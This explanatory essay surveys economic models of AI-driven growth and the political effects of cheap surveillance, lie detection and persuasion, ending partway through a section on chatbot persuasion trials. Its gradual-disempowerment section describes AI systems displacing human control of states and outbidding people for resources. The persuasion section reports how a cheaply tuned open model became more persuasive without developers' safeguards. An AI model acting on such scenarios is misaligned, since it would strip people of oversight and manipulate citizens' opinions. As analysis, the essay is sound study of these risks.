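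Faster growth could also end a great deal of poverty, provided that it reaches poor people. In twenty years, an income of $2,000 becomes about $3,000 at 2% annual growth and $23,000 at 13%. People who are already well off might care more about medicine. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) raises the possibility that AI-based research could give the average person now alive several more decades of healthy life. Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, has calculated how large a one-time risk of human extinction people should accept in return for growth of 10% a year. If the growth brings only more goods, they should accept only a small risk, because additional goods matter less to people who already have plenty. If it also halves death rates, the acceptable risk in his calculation can be as high as 25%.

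### How growth could feed on itself

Everybody can use the same idea at once, which isn't true of a machine such as a crane. A country that doubles its workers and machines can therefore make about twice as much with the ideas it already has, and any new ideas raise output further. So far, a shortage of people has limited this growth. A richer country can buy more machines, but it can only hire as many researchers as its population allows. If machines could do research too, each rise in output would pay for more machine researchers, whose ideas would raise output again.

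Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, work out how fast this loop could run. They start with an economy where machines make all the goods and technology improves at a steady rate. Output then equals the stock of capital times A, the output of one unit of capital, and it grows at

g + sA − δ

where g is the growth rate of A, s is the share of output that people invest, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. If A is 0.4 and grows at 2% a year, people invest 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out, the economy grows at 5%. After 35 years A has doubled, and the economy grows at 13%. Growth keeps speeding up in this case, but output is never infinite.

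The acceleration is much sharper when machines also do all the research. In the simplest version, technology's growth rate rises in proportion to the level of technology. If technology starts growing at 2% a year, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third just over six. The equation gives infinite output in year 50. No economy can produce an infinite amount, so growth would speed up only until it hit some limit that the equation leaves out.

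Ideas also get harder to find, which slows the loop. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, check whether this is enough to stop growth from accelerating. On the estimate they use, doubling research effort eventually makes a given set of inputs only about 25% more productive. Growth still accelerates if doubling the number of machines, with technology unchanged, raises output by more than about 60%, because the two gains together then more than double output (1.25 × 1.6 = 2). In principle, twice as many machines could make twice as much, so growth could still accelerate if shortages of land or minerals reduced that gain somewhat.

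Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument does not depend on new ideas. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the hardware to replace one worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. If software used that hardware as efficiently as the brain does, and people invested at least 20% of output, the AI workforce would expand fast enough to push growth above 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth. The result depends heavily on the brain estimate. At 10¹⁶ operations a second, still well within the range that Restrepo considers, the hardware would cost $150,000 and people would have to invest all output to reach that threshold. Cheaper chips would lower the required investment, while the cost of robot bodies would raise it. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even.

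Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built a simulation called *GATE* (2025) that adds costs and delays to the loop. Investment buys computing capacity and better algorithms, which let AI do more tasks, and part of the extra output pays for further investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with the simulation's default settings, growth may pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. For growth to pass 30% a year, AI must be able to do somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks.

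The default settings also give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. So they ran a harsher version in which investors are unsure how much AI will be able to do, developers don't count all the benefits of their research, and workers who lose a task never move to another. Growth still reached 12% by the time AI could do 40% of tasks.

GATE put the best investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Potlogea and Ho offer several explanations for the gap, such as investors' fear of regulation and taxes, but they can't say which matters most. One cause may be GATE's assumption that software can replace people in every task without robots. But GATE also leaves out all technical progress unrelated to AI, and including it would make growth faster. Epoch AI warns users that the simulation's numbers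 are much less reliable than its broad patterns.

RAND, a policy research organisation, found a much smaller effect in its simulations. Annual growth averaged 3.8 percentage points higher with fully autonomous AI than with AI that only assists people, and RAND treats this difference as an upper bound.

### Why free software would add only 2%

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, which are tasks that limit total output however well the other tasks are done. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how quickly AI will progress.

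Suppose a product takes 100 hours to make, one stage after another, and the software stage takes two of those hours. If software becomes infinitely productive, that stage takes no time and the product takes 98 hours. Output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.02), or about 2%.

This example corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. (The elasticity here measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.) In general, if tasks with a share s of total costs become free and the elasticity is σ, output is multiplied by

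(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so the factor is 1/(1 − s). Software makes up about 2% of US output, and work that people could do remotely on a computer might make up a third.

| Elasticity between tasks | Software free (2% of costs) | Computer-based work free (a third) | Nearly everything free (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% more output | 19% more | 3.6 times as much |
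| 0.5 | 2% more | 50% more | 20 times as much |
| 0.75 | 6% more | 3.4 times as much | 8,000 times as much |

At an elasticity of 1, making even one task free would give infinite output, so a great deal depends on this number.

The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because it holds the output of all other tasks constant, although office workers replaced by AI would look for other jobs. Suppose that physical work earns another third of income and capital the rest. If all the office workers moved into physical work and did it as well as the people already there, the 19% in the table would become about 48%, which is still very little for infinite productivity in a third of the economy.

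In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find evidence for a low elasticity by looking at the history of computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If firms could easily use computing in place of other things, they would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. Instead, computers' share of business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%.

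Weak links also help explain why two centuries of automation have not made growth explode. As machines made food and manufactured goods cheap, people spent less of their income on them and more on services that still needed workers. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth settled at a steady rate, and workers kept about two thirds of all income even as their share of the tasks shrank towards zero. Similarly, if some research tasks still need people, automating the others can raise the growth rate without making it explode.

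### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti first asked how much automation had contributed to past growth. No statistical office records which tasks machines have taken over, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over a little under 2% of the remaining human tasks each year.

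They then calculated that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. Apart from gains from better education, which the official figures count separately, people hardly improved at all. The economy therefore grew mainly by moving tasks from people to machines that kept getting better. If automation had stopped in 1950, and machines had kept improving only at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output from a given combination of labour and capital) would not have happened.

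Jones and Tonetti call the ChatGPT step "heroic measurement", and their results depend heavily on it. If automation had been half as fast as they measured, the minimum advantage of machines would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

They also simulate a future economy in which part of output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. In one set of simulations, machines at first continue to improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in the business sector as a whole. In the other, the gap is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry. Each set has three possible outcomes: machines eventually do every task, people always do 3% of tasks, or the tasks left to people shrink towards zero but never reach it.

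If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 in the paper's March 2026 version. The growth figures Jones presented in a talk that May are about 0.1 percentage points higher. In the talk's figures, income per person is 4% above its old trend in 2040 and 15% above it in 2060. The three endings are indistinguishable for about 75 years.

In the second set, which Jones calls "Moore's Law everywhere", growth rises much faster, reaching 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040 in the May figures. By 2040, people earn about three times what they would have earned on the old trend. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. However, this simulation starts with growth of 4.7% a year, more than twice the historical rate, so its dates are probably too early even if machines start improving that fast. Jones and Tonetti regard the two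 sets as extremes and expect something in between.

They also give a rough test of whether growth will eventually explode when human tasks dwindle but never disappear. They divide the yearly rate of automation by one minus the elasticity between tasks, add the 0.5% a year by which people are assumed to improve, and divide the total by the economy's initial growth rate of 3%. Growth explodes if the result is above 1. With an elasticity of 0.3, the result is just below 1 for the business sector, where automation is 1.7% a year, and about 2 for the computer industry, where it is about 4%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the business sector's result would be 1.3. Economists have mostly estimated the elasticity between capital and labour, which gives only an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks, so it is quite uncertain whether the economy's result is above 1.

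In the ending where machines take over every task, growth explodes and the labour share falls to zero. When people keep 3% of tasks, the labour share rises towards 100%, because what machines make becomes so cheap that almost all spending goes on the human part. Growth then falls back to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the middle case, the labour share stays at about 62%. Automating the last weak links therefore causes both the very fast growth and the disappearance of the labour share. After that, output depends only on capital, much as it follows compute in Restrepo's economy.

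### Faster or slower than the simulations

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts most of this framework but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case. The blogger thinks robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, whereas the slower simulations imply the 2040s or later. Energy and other physical inputs would then be the weak links, and the elasticity of 0.2 the latest version of the model uses for tasks would no longer matter much. The blogger also points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show any break in the trend caused by recent AI.

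That last point is a good one, since a century of steady automation can't rule out a sudden change. The 2030 date has much weaker support. It depends on rapid progress on cognitive tasks extending to jobs such as rewiring an old building or looking after a confused patient at night. The essay also doesn't run the model with its own assumptions to check whether they produce the 30% figure. Energy could also be a tight limit for a while, although investment can add power stations faster than it can add people.

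The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. Better AI methods may appear every few months, but developers have to turn them into products, and firms then have to reorganise their work. Early electric motors did little for factories until owners redesigned the buildings and the flow of work around them. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, caution and regulation slow adoption further. Jones makes a similar comparison with self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 robot car race showed that they could work.

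GATE doesn't model how slowly technologies spread, which is a serious weakness. Slow adoption matters less for the AI companies themselves. A hospital needs regulators' approval and patients' trust before it lets AI treat people, but an AI company can automate its own research without waiting for anyone else to change. Much of the feedback loop could therefore run inside a few firms well before the rest of the economy has adapted.

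### Acemoglu's estimate from 2024

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) contains the best-known low estimate. It multiplies the share of the economy that AI affects by the average cost saving. Acemoglu took about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, as exposed to AI, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of the economy. He put the saving at 27% of labour costs, which is about 14.4% of total costs because labour is only part of the cost. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 0.66% in total factor productivity over the decade.

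Jones and Tonetti note that this is less than 0.1 points a year. Aghion and Bunel (2024) questioned some of the inputs and got 0.7 points. A table in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) lists estimates of 0.25 to 0.6 points from the OECD, 0.29 points from the European Central Bank and 30% from Epoch AI.

Some of Acemoglu's inputs are now out of date. The 23% came from research on computer vision, and the savings came from early trials in which chatbots helped people write documents or answer customers. AI systems can now do much longer tasks on their own. Jones gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, which did better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam. If AI instead affects 40% of tasks, half of those are profitable to automate, and firms save 30% of the total cost of the tasks they automate, the gain is 6% over ten years,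 or about 0.6 percentage points a year.

Even with new inputs, the method's main limitation is that it counts only savings on work people already do. It leaves out new products and faster research, so it could not show explosive growth even if that were about to happen. It did give a reasonable estimate of what the chatbots of 2023 would do for existing jobs.

### Slow growth may not leave much time

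*Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a seminar with Jones and Tonetti, says the delay caused by weak links may give humanity time to deal with inequality, political problems and the risk of catastrophe. Jones is less reassuring about catastrophe, because damaging a single link can do great harm at once, whereas automating most tasks brings large gains only when the remaining tasks stop holding back output. For example, an AI system that was superhuman at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system long before growth sped up.

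AI could also cause harms that involve no attacker before it speeds up growth much. Making software free would add only about 2% to output, but it could reduce the cost of searching a city's camera footage to almost nothing. A government could then watch its citizens cheaply, even if nursing and electrical repairs had not been automated. Politics could therefore change greatly while the economy was still growing at 2.3% a year, and people who were tracking only growth would have little warning.

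## Political models of what citizens' bargaining power rests on

How far cheap surveillance would change politics depends on why governments treat their citizens well. They do so partly out of conviction and habit, and partly because citizens have bargaining power, meaning what they can obtain because a government needs their work, taxes, votes or military service, or fears their revolt. All five quantities affect this bargaining power. A lower labour share makes strikes less damaging to a ruler, and growth changes what a ruler can afford. Cheaper surveillance, persuasion and lie detection make it easier to stay in power without giving citizens what they want.

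### Concede or repress

Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001) models the bargain between a small rich elite that rules a country and a poor majority that can revolt. The elite would lose everything in a successful revolt, so it always tries to prevent one. It can redistribute some income, give everyone the vote (after which the poor majority sets the taxes), or pay for an army, and it picks the cheapest option that works.

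An invented example shows how the cost of control can determine whether a ruler makes concessions or represses. A ruler has 10 million citizens. The schools, clinics and cash payments that would keep them from revolting cost $2,000 a person each year, or $20 billion in total. Controlling them with soldiers, informers and prisons would cost $5,000 a person, or $50 billion, so the ruler makes the concessions. If software then takes over most of the watching and cuts the cost of control to $100 a person, or $1 billion, the ruler switches to repression because it is now cheaper, even if the ruler is no crueller and the citizens are just as angry as before.

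In the 2001 model, members of the elite likewise compare what the army costs each of them with what they would lose to taxes in a democracy. Very unequal societies are the most likely to stay repressive, because the rich have the most to lose from majority rule. In fairly equal societies, a little redistribution is enough to prevent unrest, so democracy arises mainly at intermediate levels of inequality. If AI concentrated income among the owners of capital, it could push a country towards repression even if soldiers became no cheaper.

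Acemoglu and Robinson argue that rulers give citizens the vote, rather than just money, because citizens don't believe a promise to keep paying. Revolts are feasible only now and then, for instance in a recession, when people have less to lose. Suppose this happens one year in ten. A ruler who pays $2,000 only when threatened pays $200 a year on average, and citizens who foresee this may revolt while they can. The vote makes the promise believable because the people who benefit from the policy then set it. By the same logic, a ruler who could always get through the years when revolt is feasible would never have to share power.

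Acemoglu and Robinson (2005), in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, support this account with cases such as the British electoral reform that Earl Grey, the prime minister, presented in 1831 "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands also passed democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany (Democratic Audit, *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*). But unrest has also ended in repression, as in El Salvador in 1932. Both outcomes fit the model, so it is hard to test without knowing what each ruler expected to lose under each alternative. The cases are stronger evidence that rulers respond to threats than that they make this particular calculation.

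In a democracy, an elite would first need to stage a coup. In the 2001 model, a coup disrupts the economy and temporarily destroys part of everyone's income, so the elite attempts one only if it would lose more under majority rule. If machines could keep the economy running through the turmoil, the elite would also lose less income from a coup.

### What a strike costs the ruler

Citizens can make repression expensive by striking as well as by revolting. Suppose the economy in the example produces $200 billion a year, and repression leads a tenth of the workforce to strike all year. If workers' pay equals what they add to output, as in the competitive models, the strike costs a tenth of labour's income. That is $12 billion when the labour share is 60% and $2 billion when it is 10%. The ruler adds this loss to the cost of control and compares the total with the $20 billion cost of concessions.

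| Cost of control per citizen | Labour share 60% | Labour share 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $62 billion: concede | $52 billion: concede |
| $1,000 | $22 billion: concede | $12 billion: repress |
| $100 | $13 billion: repress | $3 billion: repress |

In the middle row, surveillance does not get cheaper between the two columns, so the fall in the labour share alone changes the ruler's choice.

The labour share probably understates strikers' power today. The crew of a power station earns a tiny part of national income, but factories and hospitals stop if the crew walks out. In Restrepo's economy after AGI, by contrast, total output is the sum of what people and computers produce, so if everyone stopped working, output would fall by exactly the labour share, perhaps 1%. The weak links that hold back growth therefore also give workers political leverage. As automation proceeds, though, fewer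 and fewer people have that leverage, and a ruler can afford to pay a small group of indispensable technicians very well.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that landowners have been readier to use force than factory owners, partly because factory owners rely on cooperation in the workplace. An owner of fully automated factories would resemble the landowner in this respect, although saboteurs can damage a data centre more easily than a field. In 2005 Acemoglu and Robinson were optimistic about the future of democracy, partly because workers' skills were becoming more important. AI that replaced those skills would remove that reason for optimism.

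Growth can help citizens by making their demands a smaller share of output. If output rose tenfold to $2 trillion and citizens still wanted only $20 billion, concessions would cost 1% of output, down from 10%. Suppose that control costs $100 a person, that nobody strikes, and that a ruler whose repression fails loses a year's output. In the richer economy, a 1% chance of failure is enough to make concessions the ruler's better choice. In the poorer one, it takes about 10%. However, if citizens want a fixed share of output rather than a fixed sum, the chance needed stays at about 10% as the economy grows.

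### What rulers and citizens hide from each other

In these examples citizens know how strong the ruler is, but in *Democratization or repression?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) they do not. Some rulers are too weak to put down a revolt, while others could do so at some loss to themselves. If citizens could tell them apart, weak rulers would grant full democracy, stronger ones would need to grant only limited reform, and nobody would revolt.

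When citizens can't tell whether a ruler is weak, they may take a limited reform as a sign of weakness. Suppose the reform is worth $2,000 to each citizen, and a revolt would gain each of them $5,000 if the ruler is weak but lose them $3,000 if the ruler is strong. Citizens will revolt if they think the chance that the ruler is weak is above 62.5%. A ruler who fears this reaction avoids limited reforms and either represses or grants full democracy, whichever costs less. Cheaper control makes the ruler more likely to choose repression.

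Rulers are just as uncertain about their subjects. The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to say what they think, so the ruler can't know whose support is real. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. Dictators respond by overpaying the supporters they most need, but they still arrest some of the wrong people.

Another economist, Timur Kuran, used hidden opinions to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Imagine ten people who all dislike their government. One will protest alone. Two will join once they see two others protesting, a fourth needs to see three, and so on up to the tenth, who needs to see nine. Only the first person protests, and the government looks secure. Then one of the people who needed to see two protesters becomes slightly braver and needs to see only one. That person joins the first,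 and the others follow until all ten are protesting. An opinion poll that everyone answered honestly would have shown almost no change in how people felt about the government.

Cheap surveillance would let a ruler see who has begun to organise. A reliable lie detector could also reveal who is privately waiting for somebody else to start, at least if they know this about themselves. The ruler could then concentrate on those few people. If one citizen in a hundred was a potential organiser, spending $5,000 on each of them would cost $0.5 billion, a fortieth of the cost of satisfying everyone. Acts of control might also become rarer and milder, since offering the right person a job can prevent a protest as effectively as arresting them.

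Rulers also have to worry about their own officers. Anyone planning a coup must approach other people, any of whom may inform. Suppose that every officer takes a lie-detector test about loyalty once a year, and that the test catches 90% of liars. If its errors are independent, a plot among five officers escapes detection one time in 100,000. But if the same test wrongly flags 10% of honest people, an army with 10,000 officers will see about 1,000 loyal ones accused. Dismissing them would badly weaken the army and give the rest a reason to plot, so an inaccurate test brings back the dictator's dilemma. Plotters could also use a good test to check that the people they approached were not informers.

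Lie detection could also restrain rulers. Arms inspectors could ask the head of a weapons programme whether there was a hidden stockpile, without seeing the submarines. A government might send officials who sincerely didn't know, so a treaty would have to specify who must answer. Candidates for office could volunteer to answer questions about bribes, and voters might suspect those who refused. An elected government could screen its generals for coup plots, just as a dictator could. But even perfect lie detection couldn't ensure that a ruler would keep a promise, because a frightened ruler can sincerely intend to keep paying and then change plans once the danger has passed.

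Whether lie detection is used more for good or for harm depends heavily on who can make whom take the test. A dictator can order a colonel to take it, but citizens can make a president take it only if they already have courts, elections or a press that the president cannot ignore. Accurate lie detection would therefore tend to strengthen whichever side is already more powerful. The most promising exception is treaties between equally powerful states.

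### Paying to change what people want

Besides conceding and repressing, rulers can try to change citizens' minds. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to shift opinion. The model has only two policies, and the elite's preference between them can change unpredictably from one period to the next. Large shifts in opinion cost disproportionately more than small ones.

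Suppose that the cost of moving public opinion is the square of the distance in percentage points, so 10 points cost 100 units, 20 cost 400 and 30 cost 900. Policy A has 80% support, and the elite wants A this year, but there is an even chance that it will want B next year. If the elite waits, switching to B will mean moving opinion 30 points to reach an even split, which costs 900, or 450 on average given the even chance. If it moves opinion 10 points towards B now, it pays 100 and has an even chance of paying another 400 next year, for an average total of 300. The elite therefore saves money on average by making the policy it currently wants less popular.

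Kunievsky proves that whenever an elite without rivals shifts public opinion, it moves it closer to an even split. Once the public is evenly divided, a small push is always enough for the elite to get its way. Lower persuasion costs speed up the move toward an even split. In the example, if getting its way were worth only 250 units, the elite would leave opinion alone at the original costs but start shifting it if costs fell to a quarter of that level.

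Kunievsky also considers two elites with opposite aims that take turns in power, and this rivalry can reverse the effect. The rival can win over an evenly split public just as easily, so the elite in office may prefer a majority too large for the rival to overturn. In the example, a rival who would gain 250 units would move opinion by at most 16 points, so 66% support is safe. If persuasion costs a quarter as much, safety requires 82%, and if it costs less than a tenth as much, even unanimous support isn't safe. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long contest, very cheap persuasion likewise leads both elites back to an even split.

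"Polarisation" here means only an even split on one question, and the two halves need not dislike each other. The model also leaves out much of what citizens do, such as arguing back, persuading each other and noticing that someone is trying to influence them. And AI might improve forecasting as well as persuasion, in which case an elite that knew what it would want next year would often have less need for this kind of insurance. The model therefore explains why a government might want a divided public even when nobody in it gains from the division itself, but it doesn't predict that AI will divide the public. The government would have this motive only if persuasion worked well enough to be worth paying for.

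### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the bargaining argument to a world in which AI does most of the work. They think governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who holds power. Once AI brings in the money instead, the first reason disappears. A government funded by taxes on AI companies gets no return on schools, and a company gets none on training or good salaries. To the common objection that parents will always want human teachers, they reply that the demand may well remain, but nobody with money will have a reason to pay for the schools.

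The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than their neighbours. A government that sells oil doesn't need productive taxpayers, so it can neglect them. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine expect the curse to be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil runs out and needs people to pump and guard it, while AI could keep improving and replace soldiers and officials.

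The oil states give the theory mixed support. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned a little over $8,000 a person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the welfare states of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to credible threats of revolt. If they are right, the threat of revolt protected Omanis more than the taxes they paid did. This fits the model of concession and repression better than it fits a theory about revenue alone.

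Researchers also disagree on whether oil makes countries autocratic. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, describe many hundreds of books and articles that link oil to autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth. Much of this work compares oil states with other countries, which may differ in many other ways. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found no sign that growing dependence on resources made them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until governments took over the oil industry in the 1970s, and that the harm to democracy appears after that. Their reply suggests that the effect depends on who collects the money. With AI, the collector could be a government, a few companies or many shareholders.

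Replies to readers under the online version of *The Intelligence Curse* defend the view that the curse is a problem of incentives, citing the political scientist Terry Karl's work on how oil revenue shapes a state's institutions. But Karl also holds that institutions shape the economy. Norway, for example, had a stable democracy and an honest bureaucracy before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. *The Intelligence Curse* also cites Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Drago and Laine accept this finding and conclude that democracy is probably necessary to avoid the curse. Their argument is therefore much more alarming for autocracies than for established democracies, unless AI also weakens democratic institutions from within.

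They don't expect revolts to protect people as they did in Oman. A ruler who makes concessions under threat still has no reason of their own to invest in citizens, and can return to repression once the threat has passed. With advanced AI, a government might also detect nearly every threat early, and cheap armed drones might defeat any uprising it missed. The first two objections restate the problem of the unbelievable promise. The third matters most, because without it autocrats would still have to fear their citizens, but it depends on what surveillance and drones can actually do.

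### Gradual disempowerment

In the intelligence curse, some people still hold power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even these people might eventually lose it. They think economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because none could run without human labour and thought. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

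A state depends on its citizens in several ways. They pay taxes, so the government gains when they are productive. They staff the police and the army, so it can't antagonise them too badly, and individual officers can refuse an order. They also write and apply the laws, with some discretion in hard cases. A government that automates all this may become more efficient and less corrupt, and crime may fall. Elections may continue, but politicians who rely on AI systems to advise them, draft their bills and explain existing law may make fewer and fewer decisions themselves. This can happen without anyone planning it. A ministry might automate its paperwork to save money, and a country that keeps humans in charge of its defence might worry about falling behind one that doesn't.

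Kulveit and colleagues also explain why the obvious remedies could backfire. If wages collapsed, the government could tax AI companies to pay everyone an income, and citizens would not starve. But the problem would move from the economy to politics, because citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Similarly, a government that protected its citizens from manipulative AI content would need power over what they read. Companies that profit from AI can also spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising against any limits.

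In the last step of the argument, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and humanity may die out. Each earlier step has a recognisable mechanism, but this one requires that people lose control of the law and of AI systems nearly everywhere, and that no government with enough power left reverses course. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate its probability. They distinguish it from a milder outcome, which requires fewer assumptions, in which people are richer than ever but have little say over where their society is going.

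This kind of shift could begin long before AI can do everything. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, gives the example of public consultations. Officials have often treated a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its writer cares and knows something about the subject. When anyone can produce such a letter in seconds, officials can't tell strong feeling from a passing whim, even if every letter is honest and comes from a real citizen. An agency may also receive more letters than it can read. Citizens then lose some influence, even if they keep their jobs and rights.

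### Votes, shares and rival users of the same tools

Both theories have to explain why people who can vote would let this happen. Pensioners do little paid work and can hardly go on strike, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, at least partly because they vote in large numbers. This shows that a group can do well without being economically useful, though the example isn't conclusive, because pensioners live among workers who support them and expect to grow old themselves. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes protect people only if voters can work out what they want and officials carry it out, and that AI could weaken both. That is possible, but then falling wages alone wouldn't be enough, and the argument depends on how persuasive AI is and how much governments delegate to it.

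People could also own the capital that replaces them. Shareholders don't need wages, and they can fund parties or refuse to invest. But shares are worth something only while courts enforce the owners' claims, and the poorer half of American households own hardly any. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that even large owners would be safe, and cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite a strong starting position. This example gives their doubt only limited support, because the aristocrats lost ground over several generations and many of them stayed rich. But most people in a fully automated economy would start with less power than the aristocrats had.

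Opposition groups can use AI too. The 2001 model assumes that the poor act as one, because everyone who joins a successful revolt gains by it. In their book, Acemoglu and Robinson more realistically count the difficulty of organising among the reasons serious threats are rare. AI could make organising easier by translating leaflets, planning logistics or finding people with the same grievance. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that easier coordination might make new kinds of institutions possible. Kulveit and colleagues hope for AI delegates that bargain on people's behalf, and for faster and more representative forms of democracy.

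Equal access to software would not make a government and an opposition group equally powerful, because only the government can put cameras on every street, demand records from phone companies and jail the people it finds. The government's advantage is smaller in persuasion, where a dissident with a laptop can reach the same audience as a ministry unless the ministry controls the network. Its advantage is greatest in lie detection, which requires the power to make someone answer questions.

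Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, for example by tracking the labour share and the role of AI in courts and security forces. They would also tax AI revenues and require human oversight of critical decisions, but they regard such limits as stopgaps, because a country that gives up the economic benefits of AI may lose ground to one that doesn't. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping people's loss of influence.

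Democracy could also survive but do less for the majority. Acemoglu and Robinson predicted something like this in 2005, before AI was much of a consideration. They expected coups to become rarer, but they also saw trade unions and left-wing parties losing strength, and thought elites would probably get better at influencing elections and legislation. Unless workers and voters found new ways to organise, the result would be a secure democracy that redistributed little. A falling labour share would push in the same direction, without rulers needing to use military force.

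## Persuasion experiments and election campaigns

In Kunievsky's model, an elite pays to shift public opinion only when persuasion works well enough to be worth the money. Since 2025, researchers have measured how well chatbots persuade by having them argue with thousands of people. The cost of persuasion is harder to estimate from these results, because most of the money is spent on getting people to listen.

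### How a persuasion trial works

Researchers usually recruit people online, pay them a small fee, and ask how much they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns some of them to chat with an AI system that argues for the statement. The others, the control group, typically chat about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again, and some researchers ask once more weeks or months later to see how much of the change has lasted.

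Suppose both groups start at an average of 40, and the chatbot group ends at 52 and the control group at 42. The chat's effect is the 10-point difference between their final averages. The control group's 2-point rise has other causes, perhaps that people had longer to think. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in their politics and stubbornness, so the chat is the only systematic difference between them. The comparison can still be biased if people who find the chatbot annoying leave before the second rating, so researchers also report how many people dropped out of each group.

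An effect of 10 points can mean that more or less than a tenth of voters switched sides. Suppose a scale runs from 0 (certain to vote against a candidate) to 100 (certain to vote for them), and the candidate's opponents are spread evenly between 0 and 50. If a chat moves each opponent up by 4 points, only the 8% who started above 46 cross the middle. If all of them had started below 40, none would cross, though the measured effect would still be 4 points. Some researchers instead measure the percentage of people who support a policy. Even that only records stated opinions, and people may change their minds again before polling day or not vote.

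### Facts, true and false

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three trials with 76,977 UK adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which was later published in *Science*. Participants could leave after two rounds of messages and still collect their fee, but on average they stayed for seven rounds and nine minutes. A chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the chat's effect remained.

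Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training added about 1.6 points. How developers trained a model after that stage mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of twelve possible replies would be most persuasive. When a small, freely downloadable model always sent the reply predicted to be most persuasive, its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore run a persuasive chatbot without any safeguards that large developers build into theirs.

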